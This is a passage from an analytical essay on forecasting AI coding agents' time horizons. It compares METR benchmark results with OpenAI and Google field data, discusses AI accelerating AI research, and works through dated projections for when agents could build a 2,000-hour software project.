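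Agents can also make conflicting changes. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes nine scripted scenarios, most of them with potential conflicts. Without coordination, one succeeded. Warning agents about conflicts raised this to four, but the warnings came too late when agents were editing at the same time. All nine succeeded when a planner scheduled the work to avoid conflicts. Agents can also duplicate each other's work. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) reports that a shared log of who was doing what cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to zero, although the log was Sarkar's own tool.

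Changes that merge without visible conflict but don't work together are harder to deal with. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) uses hidden tests to look for such failures in combined patches from separate agents. An agent's own tests can easily miss them, as the Illinois runs show. On solar, the main agent added a check that rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, a pattern that every Solidity import statement contains. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and none revealed the problem. Single agents also made mistakes of this kind, but Lyu and colleagues found that teams failed more tests because of them.

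Goals can also drift when agents rely on notes and checks that cover only part of the project. In one of the long runs on delta, the single agent's notes listed only syntax highlighting as unfinished. When its session resumed, it spent an hour checking that feature, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents started in fresh sessions read the manual as well as the notes, checked a wider range of features, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

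Luan's system guards against drift by allowing the validator to add tests but not to weaken them to suit what the implementer has built. This works well when the validator can compare everything with an existing program, but on a new product every agent could build its part correctly while following a plan for something customers don't want.

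## Comparing test results with everyday software work

Test designers choose the tasks, write complete instructions, and decide in advance what counts as success, whereas people at work just ask for what they need. Records of how agents perform on these everyday requests, called field data, are therefore a useful check on time horizons. The most detailed field data come from inside AI companies, and in November 2026 they led to a dispute over whether METR's chart is badly misleading.

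### How companies produce field data

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company calculated success rates from records of its researchers' work with coding agents. OpenAI used an agentic classifier, an agent that goes through the records and sorts them. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and recorded whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to intervene. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any result based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

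OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by kind of work, using Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

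These records differ from METR's tests in almost every respect:

| | METR's tests | OpenAI's field data |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | The designers of the suite | Staff who want something done |
| Where does the human time come from? | Timed attempts by newcomers, or estimates | Estimates only |
| Can people help? | No | Yes, and OpenAI records it |
| Who decides whether the agent succeeded? | Mostly scoring code | A classifier, from the records |

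Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the success rate. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Interventions are also hard to interpret, because someone may step in when the agent is stuck or when they have changed their mind about what they want. Counting only tasks in which nobody intervened is the right way to measure unsupervised work, but it will understate what agents could have done if left alone.

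### What OpenAI and Google found

In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen since January. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) used an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's main figures. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

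The success rate also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Task length may explain part of this difference, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than writing serving code.

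Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, misread the second figure as a 75% failure rate. The 75% includes tasks that agents completed after someone helped them, so the true failure rate could be much lower. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so over 70% of these tasks would have succeeded in the end. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

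Agents that need this much help can still be very valuable. According to EconoTimes, when OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff.

Google's figures are less detailed but broadly similar. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on the model of that name, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people are still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

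Agents made about 12% of the changes alone, far below OpenAI's 46%, but the two figures measure different things. A code change can be a single line or several days' work, and companies usually have stricter standards for code that customers depend on than for a researcher's experiment.

### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

Naam argues from these figures that METR's chart is wrong. He thinks the need for automatic scoring leads benchmark designers to favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones found in real work, even in computer science. He credits METR with understanding this and trying to fix it.

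Naam compared the task length at which agents inside OpenAI and Google succeed 80% of the time with the 80% horizon that the same models should have on METR's chart, which he estimated from ECI scores. The estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios for the original *AI 2027* scenario were even higher, at 111 and 114.

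Naam's 26.7-hour estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which he based on task-length data in the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Dividing by these ratios gives the internal horizons:

OpenAI: 26.7 hours / 133 = about 12 minutes

Google: 26.7 hours / 177 = about 9 minutes

The larger ratios are less informative because they compare one company's everyday results with the estimated horizon of a different, stronger model. Naam discusses the criticism that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. This might explain why 133 is so much larger than 33, but it can't explain the ratio of 33, which comes from comparing the same models.

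Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its agents do better in everyday work. Naam complains that the company has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI's data, and calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment irresponsible. According to METR, Anthropic said it made them to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

Finally, Naam claims that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

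### Checking the size of the gap

Naam's ratios depend on the conversion from ECI points to hours, which seems to give horizons about three to four times as long as METR's own tests did in November. Correcting for this would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 8- and 12-fold, and the 41-fold gap to between 10- and 15-fold. The ratios also use 80% horizons, which are more disputed than 50% horizons.

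OpenAI's figures allow a comparison that avoids both problems. METR's formula needs only two success rates to produce a curve, and OpenAI gives two for October. We can treat the two groups of tasks as if they all had the length in the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale, which is 170 minutes for the first group and 339 minutes for the second. The second length is double the first, so the difference in log-odds gives the slope directly:

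log-odds at 46% = −0.16, and at 35% = −0.62, so b = 0.46

The curve reaches 50% at:

log2(t) = log2(170) − 0.16 / 0.46 = 7.06, so t = 133 minutes, or 2.2 hours

METR's tests put the best models at about 40 hours, 18 times as long. The gap is therefore large even without the index, though it is about half the size of Naam's main figure. The comparison is rough because it relies on two data points with no published error bars, and because some of OpenAI's researchers may have used weaker models than the one METR tested.

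The slope of 0.46 lies between those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's tests, which suggests that agents' chances of success fall with task length at about the same rate in everyday software work as on a benchmark.

The same calculation for March shows how far the claim of a growing gap depends on the success rate:

| Inside OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
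| Unaided success, 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would produce 3.8-fold growth over the same seven months. The horizon of OpenAI's agents at 80% success grew far less than this, as Naam says, but their horizon at 50% success grew only moderately less. It doubled about every five months, just above the 4.9-month upper limit of METR's 95% interval.

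The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures here, because October's success rates are close to 50% and the curve hardly has to extend beyond them. The 80% figures come from extending a curve based on tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. Naam may have also used OpenAI's results for shorter tasks, which would make his 80% horizons more reliable than the ones in the table.

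### Do people delegate harder tasks as agents improve?

One reply to Naam is that people give agents harder work as the agents get better, which hides some of the improvement. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures don't isolate changes in capability.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March were routine, and agents completed 28% of those and 3% of the difficult ones:

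March: 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 3% = 23%

By October, agents complete 70% of the routine tasks and 30% of the difficult ones, but researchers have become more ambitious and only 40% of the tasks are routine:

October: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

These match OpenAI's totals. If researchers had kept delegating the same mix as in March, the success rate would have been 62%.

But people also learn what agents are good at, and this can make improvement look faster than it is. Monitoring training runs was one of the kinds of work that grew most at OpenAI between January and August, and agents are much better at it than at writing serving code. If 20% of all tasks shifted from serving code to monitoring, the average success rate would rise by about 11 percentage points without any improvement in the agents:

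0.2 × (79% − 25%) = 10.8 points

The reply is correct that the mix of tasks matters, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI's figures understate or overstate progress. OpenAI could find out by saving a few hundred requests from March, with the files as they were then, and giving them to newer agents.

Field data also includes little high-level planning, because people rarely ask agents to do it. Any failures at planning would hardly appear in the records, so agents' success rate on delegated work is probably higher than it would be on everything a researcher does.

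### Tasks that nobody could complete

Another reply is that some everyday requests are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is in someone else's system, or to find an improvement that doesn't exist. METR checked its original suite for impossible tasks, but nobody checks ordinary requests.

Like broken tasks in a benchmark, impossible requests have the greatest effect on high success rates. If they made up 20% of the total, any real agent would have an 80% horizon of zero. Recalculating OpenAI's October curve using only the possible tasks shows how much this could matter:

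| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, accounting for them would shrink the gap between METR's tests and OpenAI's records at 50% success from 18-fold to about 10-fold. Impossible tasks alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and they wouldn't make it grow unless they became more common.

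### Whose hours?

The largest part of the gap may come from different definitions of human time. METR's times are for newcomers, while OpenAI describes its own only as estimates of how long a human would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the company's systems, a one-hour task on OpenAI's scale involves much more work than a one-hour task on METR's.

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. At those ratios, a task that takes an experienced employee 2.2 hours would count as 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale. This could explain much or all of the 18-fold gap. OpenAI or METR could test this by comparing the OpenAI classifier's estimates of human times for METR's tasks with the measured times.

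Naam's practical point would still hold under such an explanation. A manager will be disappointed if they equate a 40-hour task with a week of an experienced employee's work and expect an agent to complete it alone half the time. The field data are a better guide. Naam's claim that the chart is also wrong about the speed of progress is harder to defend, since the 50% horizon inside OpenAI more than doubled in seven months.

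### Costly tasks and slow feedback

METR's November results support part of Naam's argument. Kinniment and colleagues found that when two tasks take people equally long, agents do worse on the costlier one, and that agents' results on METR's costly tasks are closer to OpenAI's results. The choice of whose hours are used to measure task length therefore can't explain the whole gap, because the gap shrinks on METR's own costlier tasks.

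Agents probably do better on benchmarks than on everyday software work partly because they get more practice at benchmark-like tasks. Developers train agents on enormous numbers of attempts, which they can afford only when each attempt is cheap to set up, run and score. Agents therefore have far fewer chances to learn tasks that tie up expensive hardware or need an expert to judge the result. Companies do a lot of this work, but benchmark designers have good financial reasons to avoid it.

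Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents lag behind experts where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America reports two examples. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a similar explanation. It says reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

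Large software projects include some work with quick, clear feedback and some without. An agent can find out within seconds whether its code compiles, but a team may not discover for months that it chose the wrong database or built a feature nobody wanted. Even a modest patch can pass its tests and still fail a maintainer's review, as METR found in March. A time horizon based mainly on tasks with quick, clear feedback will therefore be most misleading for projects that depend heavily on decisions whose flaws take months to appear.

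### From more code to finished software

Even a high success rate on individual tasks doesn't guarantee that more software reaches users. At OpenAI, agent use has grown fast. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI attributes that increase partly to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, as well as to more activity.

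OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had grown a lot over that period, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared programmers' coding activity with the software they release. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't keep pace with coding activity either.

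If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, there is more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. The extra activity may have made releases bigger or better, but some of it probably went into code that nobody needed, or projects that people started because starting had become easier.

The rest of the work on a release may also not have sped up. Suppose coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before:

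new time per release = 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of the old time

If each release takes 0.77 times as long as before, the team can produce 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3 times as many releases, which is the increase that Demirer and colleagues found. Even if coding took no time, the remaining work would take 0.64 times as long as the original total, so the team could produce only 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6 times as many releases. OpenAI similarly expects that in its own research, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and limit further progress.

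## Forecasting when agents will complete a project of a given size

To forecast when agents will be able to do a particular project, you need the project's human time, a current time horizon and a doubling time:

waiting time = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

The target is the time a human would need to complete the project, and the logarithm is the number of doublings between today's horizon and that target. Nearly all of the error comes from choosing the numbers, which also takes much longer than the minute of arithmetic.

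### Defining the project

Suppose a hotel chain wants agents to build a new booking system. It first has to define success precisely enough for an outsider to check. For example, the agents get written requirements and no further help, and the system has to pass hidden tests and then run alongside the old one for a month without losing a booking. A prototype might take people a tenth as long to build, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would be able to build it a year earlier.

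The next step is to estimate how long the project would take humans. Timesheets from similar projects, excluding meetings, are a good start. If there are none, several engineers can estimate each part separately. METR's hours are those of a skilled newcomer, so an estimate for staff who already know the company's systems has to be raised. For a system built from scratch, the increase is probably much smaller than the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found on its own code.

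Suppose the answer is 2,000 hours, or 12 person-months, and the engineers' estimates ranged from 1,000 to 4,000. An error of a factor of two would shift the forecast by only one doubling, or 3.6 months.

The hotel chain also has to choose a success rate. When the 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, agents will have an even chance of completing a project of this size, but somebody's agents will probably have completed one long before. With the slopes of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, METR's formula already gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 4 to 9% chance of completing one. It is therefore reasonable to expect the first such system somewhere in the world about now. The hotel chain has only one booking system to build, so it would want a success rate of 80% or more.

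### From 40 hours to 2,000

The starting horizon should come from a suite with many tasks the agent fails, for the reasons given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The November figure of about 40 hours is therefore a better starting point than any estimate from the older suite.

Kinniment and colleagues extended their trend in the simplest way and got a 50% horizon of 200 hours in July 2027. The formula gives about the same date:

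3.6 × log2(200 ÷ 40) = 8.4 months after November 2026

(In March 2026, METR's researchers spent two hours pretending to have AIs with a horizon of about 200 hours, to see what working with them might be like. METR's *Notes*, a page of its less formal research, lists a write-up.)

The booking system is ten times as large, which is 3.3 more doublings:

3.6 × log2(2,000 ÷ 200) = 12 months after July 2027, or July 2028

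The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months. Starting from the 40 hours that METR measured, the wait is therefore 12 to 28 months, which gives a date between November 2027 and March 2029. If we instead hold the July 2027 point fixed, the wait from that point is 7 to 16 months, which gives February to November 2028. This second range is too narrow because the July point depends on the same doubling time.

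Even that range depends on the 40 hours being exact. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about 4 months earlier or later. Changing the tasks also moves horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR expanded its suite in January, enough to bring a forecast forward by 2 months.

The error from assuming that all doublings are equally hard is harder to quantify. Nguyen and Fithian found that they aren't, at least for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. They recommend reading time horizons together with plots that show how well human time predicts AI difficulty, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. Nobody has such a plot for tasks of 200 to 2,000 hours, and all 3.3 doublings after July 2027 fall in that range.

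### Higher reliability and everyday work

Asking for 80% instead of 50% adds about 2.5 doublings, if future agents' success falls with task length as GPT-5's did. GPT-5's two horizons, as tdo reported them, were 137 and 25 minutes:

log2(137 ÷ 25) = 2.5 doublings, or about 9 months

The date for the booking system moves from July 2028 to April 2029. Using Claude Opus 4.5's flatter curve would instead add 3.4 doublings, or a year.

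Another adjustment is for the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam estimated a 33-fold gap inside OpenAI at 80% success, which adds 5 doublings:

log2(33) = 5 doublings, or about 18 months

The date is now October 2030. This assumes that the horizon for everyday work doubles as fast as the horizon on tests, which Naam disputes. If the horizon for everyday work instead doubles every five months, roughly the rate that OpenAI's records imply at 50% success, the date moves to May 2032.

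The hotel chain shouldn't automatically add the whole 18 months. Part of the gap probably exists because OpenAI's estimates are for people who know its systems, so if the chain has already converted its staff's hours into a newcomer's hours, adding all 18 months would count that part twice. How much of the rest applies depends on the project. A booking system with exact rules and good tests is closer to METR's tasks than one whose requirements will change once hotel managers try it.

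### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. The best evidence that growth could speed up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

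The reported roughly twofold speed-up was 1.9 times on the benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. For someone who will use the best model on the market, 1.4 is probably more relevant.

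The scores of Anthropic's public models alone are also consistent with a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI on its own still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

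METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters most for a forecast, but it is also one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

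### How a doubling could compound

A twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. (She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts.) Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the progress and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

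0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labor and experiments matter equally, so the pace of new algorithms rises with the square root of labor. Tripling the pace without more experiments then takes nine times as much labor. Her range is four to nine times as much labor because she allows for a smaller speed-up in algorithms.

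She then raises this to perhaps ten times, because the easiest improvements come first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close, but people are not very good at judging how much faster a tool makes them.

Progress could accelerate very quickly if better AI keeps speeding up researchers, who then build better AI sooner. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in her model, ideas get harder to find and the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to maintain the current pace. If the speedup stayed at ten times, progress would gradually slow down.

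It is also easy to count the speed-up twice. METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes models that companies released after October 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration began. Halving it to 1.8 months would bring the 50% date for the booking system forward to September 2027, but would be justified only if progress doubled in speed again. A smaller adjustment is to assume that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. For *n* doublings, the wait is then:

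waiting time = 3.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

Going from 40 hours to 2,000 requires 5.64 doublings, which take 16 months under this formula instead of 20. The formula shouldn't be extrapolated far, because it implies infinitely many doublings within three years.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses several methods to forecast when AI could take over AI research. Its main milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would choose its automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the team member who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all said it would probably happen in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down much.

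| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much AI speeds up research per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
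| Extending Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The closeness of these dates is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the methods mostly use information from one company and the team says METR's report influenced the forecasts more than any other source. The first row is especially doubtful. Lifland and colleagues took METR to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, but in even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this by November had been less than 4%. Keeping only the runs that predicted it helps if only the model's settings were wrong, but not if the model itself was. The team looked for the reason and reached no strong conclusion. It also published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

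Some forecasts made before the assessment gave much later dates. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified, eight-parameter version of the group's model, which predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated in about 2032.

None of these dates is for a software project, but an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff should be able to build a booking system. Anyone who accepts the group's forecast should therefore expect AI to be able to complete the 2,000-hour project by 2028 at the latest. That is close to the steady trend's date of July 2028 for a 50% chance of success, but the two forecasts differ by years on when AI will have an 80% chance in everyday work.

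### What could slow growth

Computing power is the most predictable limit on how fast time horizons grow. In the past, training compute grew three- to fourfold a year, and time horizons grew at a similar rate. Reinforcement learning has probably made horizons grow faster since then, but the compute used for it can't grow faster than total compute for long. Some forecasters expect total compute to grow more slowly after about 2030, when keeping up the pace would cost trillions of dollars.

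The timing matters here. A limit that arrives in 2030 makes no difference to a project that agents can do in July 2028, but it could delay the October 2030 date considerably. The limit on reinforcement learning could arrive much sooner. Suppose growth slows steadily over the next year until horizons double every seven months. The horizon reaches about 230 hours in November 2027, and the remaining doublings take another 22 months:

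7 × log2(2,000 ÷ 230) = 22 months, or September 2029

AI could offset some of this by finding better algorithms, but in Cotra's model researchers need compute for their experiments, so a shortage would also slow that search.

A shortage of suitable training tasks is more speculative. Practice on large projects is slow and expensive. A 19-day MirrorCode run cost $2,600. At that price, a thousand attempts at one task would cost $2.6 million, which a large AI company can easily afford, but a thousand attempts at each of a thousand tasks would cost $2.6 billion, and each round would take almost three weeks. Existing programs provide plenty of tasks for training agents to rebuild software, but not for training them to work out what hotel managers want. Agents may not need to practice on full-length projects if skills from shorter tasks carry over, as they seem to have done so far.

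Timing people on long test tasks is expensive, which makes AI agents' progress harder to measure but doesn't slow it down. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

Large projects also contain more decisions that are hard to check, and the acceleration that Epoch AI found may not extend to those. But agents' judgment is improving too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated models' attempts to design new AI evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters have no doubling time for this part of the project.

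### Combining the scenarios

A single best guess would hide most of this disagreement. It is better to work out a date under each scenario and then give each scenario a probability. For the booking system, starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the dates are:

| Growth in the time horizon | 50% success, work like METR's tests | 80% success, work like METR's tests | 80% success, everyday work (33-fold gap) |
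|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up, each doubling 10% shorter than the last | March 2028 | August 2028 | February 2029 |
| Steady at 3.6 months | July 2028 | April 2029 | October 2030 |
| Slows to seven months by November 2027 | September 2029 | February 2031 | January 2034 |
| Levels off below the target | No date | No date | No date |

Moving one column to the right in the table often changes the forecast date as much as moving down one row. Two people who argue about whether growth is exponential may disagree less than they think if one is thinking of a benchmark and the other of a working system.

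The hotel chain wants 80% success, so it needs the last two columns. Suppose it gives the four rows chances of 25%, 40%, 25% and 10%, and thinks its project is equally likely to belong in either column. These weights are only an illustration. The dates can't simply be averaged, since one row has none, but the chain can add up the chances of all the cases that arrive by a given year. By the end of 2029, those are both cases in the first row and one in the second:

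25% + 0.5 × 40% = 45%

This treats each date as exact. A simulation can include the other errors. It picks a row and a column at random according to their weights, picks errors for the starting horizon and the project's size, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. Taking a factor of 2.3 for the horizon and 2 for the size as one standard deviation each, the results are:

| By the end of | Chance that agents can build the system with 80% success |
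|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% |
| 2029 | 46% |
| 2030 | 63% |
| 2031 | 75% |

The median forecast is spring 2030, almost two years after the date from the simple formula. There is a 10% chance that agents can complete a project of this size by September 2028, and a 10% chance that growth levels off first and they can't complete one within any period the chain can plan for.

The choice of weights affects the forecast far more than the extra errors, which barely changed the figure for 2029. Someone persuaded by the AI Futures Project might give the rows 70%, 20%, 8% and 2%, and get an 80% chance by the end of 2029. A skeptic who gave them 10%, 25%, 45% and 20% would get about 25%. Publishing the weights with the result lets readers who disagree substitute their own.

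Treating the rows and columns as independent is a simplification. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, it has probably also become better at messy work, so the combination of fast growth and a 33-fold gap should get less weight than it has here.

### When to use a whole-program benchmark instead

If the hotel chain only wanted its old booking system moved to a new programming language, most of this calculation would be unnecessary. The old system would fully specify how the new one should behave, and benchmarks such as MirrorCode test almost exactly this kind of work. In March, Cotra noted that agents had done better on very well-specified projects, such as a browser and a C compiler, than a naive reading of their time horizons would suggest. A forecast based on time horizons would therefore probably give the chain too late a date.

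To forecast from such a benchmark, take the share of programs that agents complete and extend its log-odds in a straight line. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56% of MirrorCode's programs in June 2026, and the benchmark's designers think the best models of a year earlier would have completed about 30%:

log-odds at 30% = −0.85, and at 56% = 0.24, a rise of 1.09 in a year

log-odds at 80% = 1.39, so the wait is (1.39 − 0.24) ÷ 1.09 = 1.05 years

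That gives mid-2027 for 80% of the programs, without any estimate of human time. The date is rough because the 30% is a guess and two points aren't enough to tell whether the trend is a straight line. It is also specific to MirrorCode's mix of programs, so the chain should look at results for programs about as large as its own, run with a token budget it would pay for.

Many projects combine copying an existing program with building something new. The new system might have to calculate prices exactly as the old one does but offer guests a new way to book. The chain could use a whole-program benchmark to forecast when agents can build the pricing, and the time horizon, adjusted for everyday work, to forecast when they can build the rest. Agents can do the whole project only when they can do both parts, so the chain would plan around the later date.

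## Checking past forecasts and updating them

Forecasters have published dated predictions of time horizons since early 2025, and METR has now measured enough models to check some of them. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend and expected agents to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate within about five years, with a window from 2027 to 2031. A month later, *AI 2027* included a chart in which the 80% horizon grew at an accelerating rate. That August, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* why he now expected slower progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Cotra made one forecast in January 2026 and replaced it in March.

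| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Measurement | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | One-month tasks (167 hours) at 50% success between 2027 and 2031 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, accelerating curve | April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | Much too fast |
| Greenblatt | August 2025 | Two-week tasks (80 hours) at 50% around the start of 2028 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Open, probably too slow |
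| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 (20th to 80th percentile: 15 to 40) | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Too slow |
| Cotra | March 2026 | Over 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November 2026 | Probably too fast |

It is too early to tell whether the first forecast is right. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach 167 hours in mid-2027, near the early end of the forecast's window.

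### Why most forecasts were too slow

Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, such as an 8-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He then halved his probability of very short timelines, and lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. For the next two years he expected horizons to double every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the expanded suite, that rate gives the following for November 2026, 470 days after its release:

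214 × 2^(470/170) = 1,454 minutes, or about 24 hours

METR's figure was about 40 hours. If the current trend continues, it would double again by March 2027, and agents would then be able to complete the two-week tasks in his forecast about ten months earlier than he predicted.

His own figures showed faster growth, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 and 185 in 2024. But he thought the release of o3 might have been a one-time jump, with progress close to the historical average afterwards.

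Cotra made a similar choice in January. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. About two weeks later, METR published its expanded suite, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, this would have given her:

5 × 2^(402/131) = 42 hours

In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says his early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and agents stayed on the faster one. Most forecasters on LEAP, a panel he belongs to, expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, which agents reached in April.

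There was some reason to distrust the faster trend. Only six data points supported it when METR first mentioned it, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026. That post predicted a slowdown that hasn't appeared yet. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, from 2025, did better by extending the faster trend, though it called the exercise irresponsible. It forecast that agents would complete month-long tasks by the end of 2027, which now looks slightly late.

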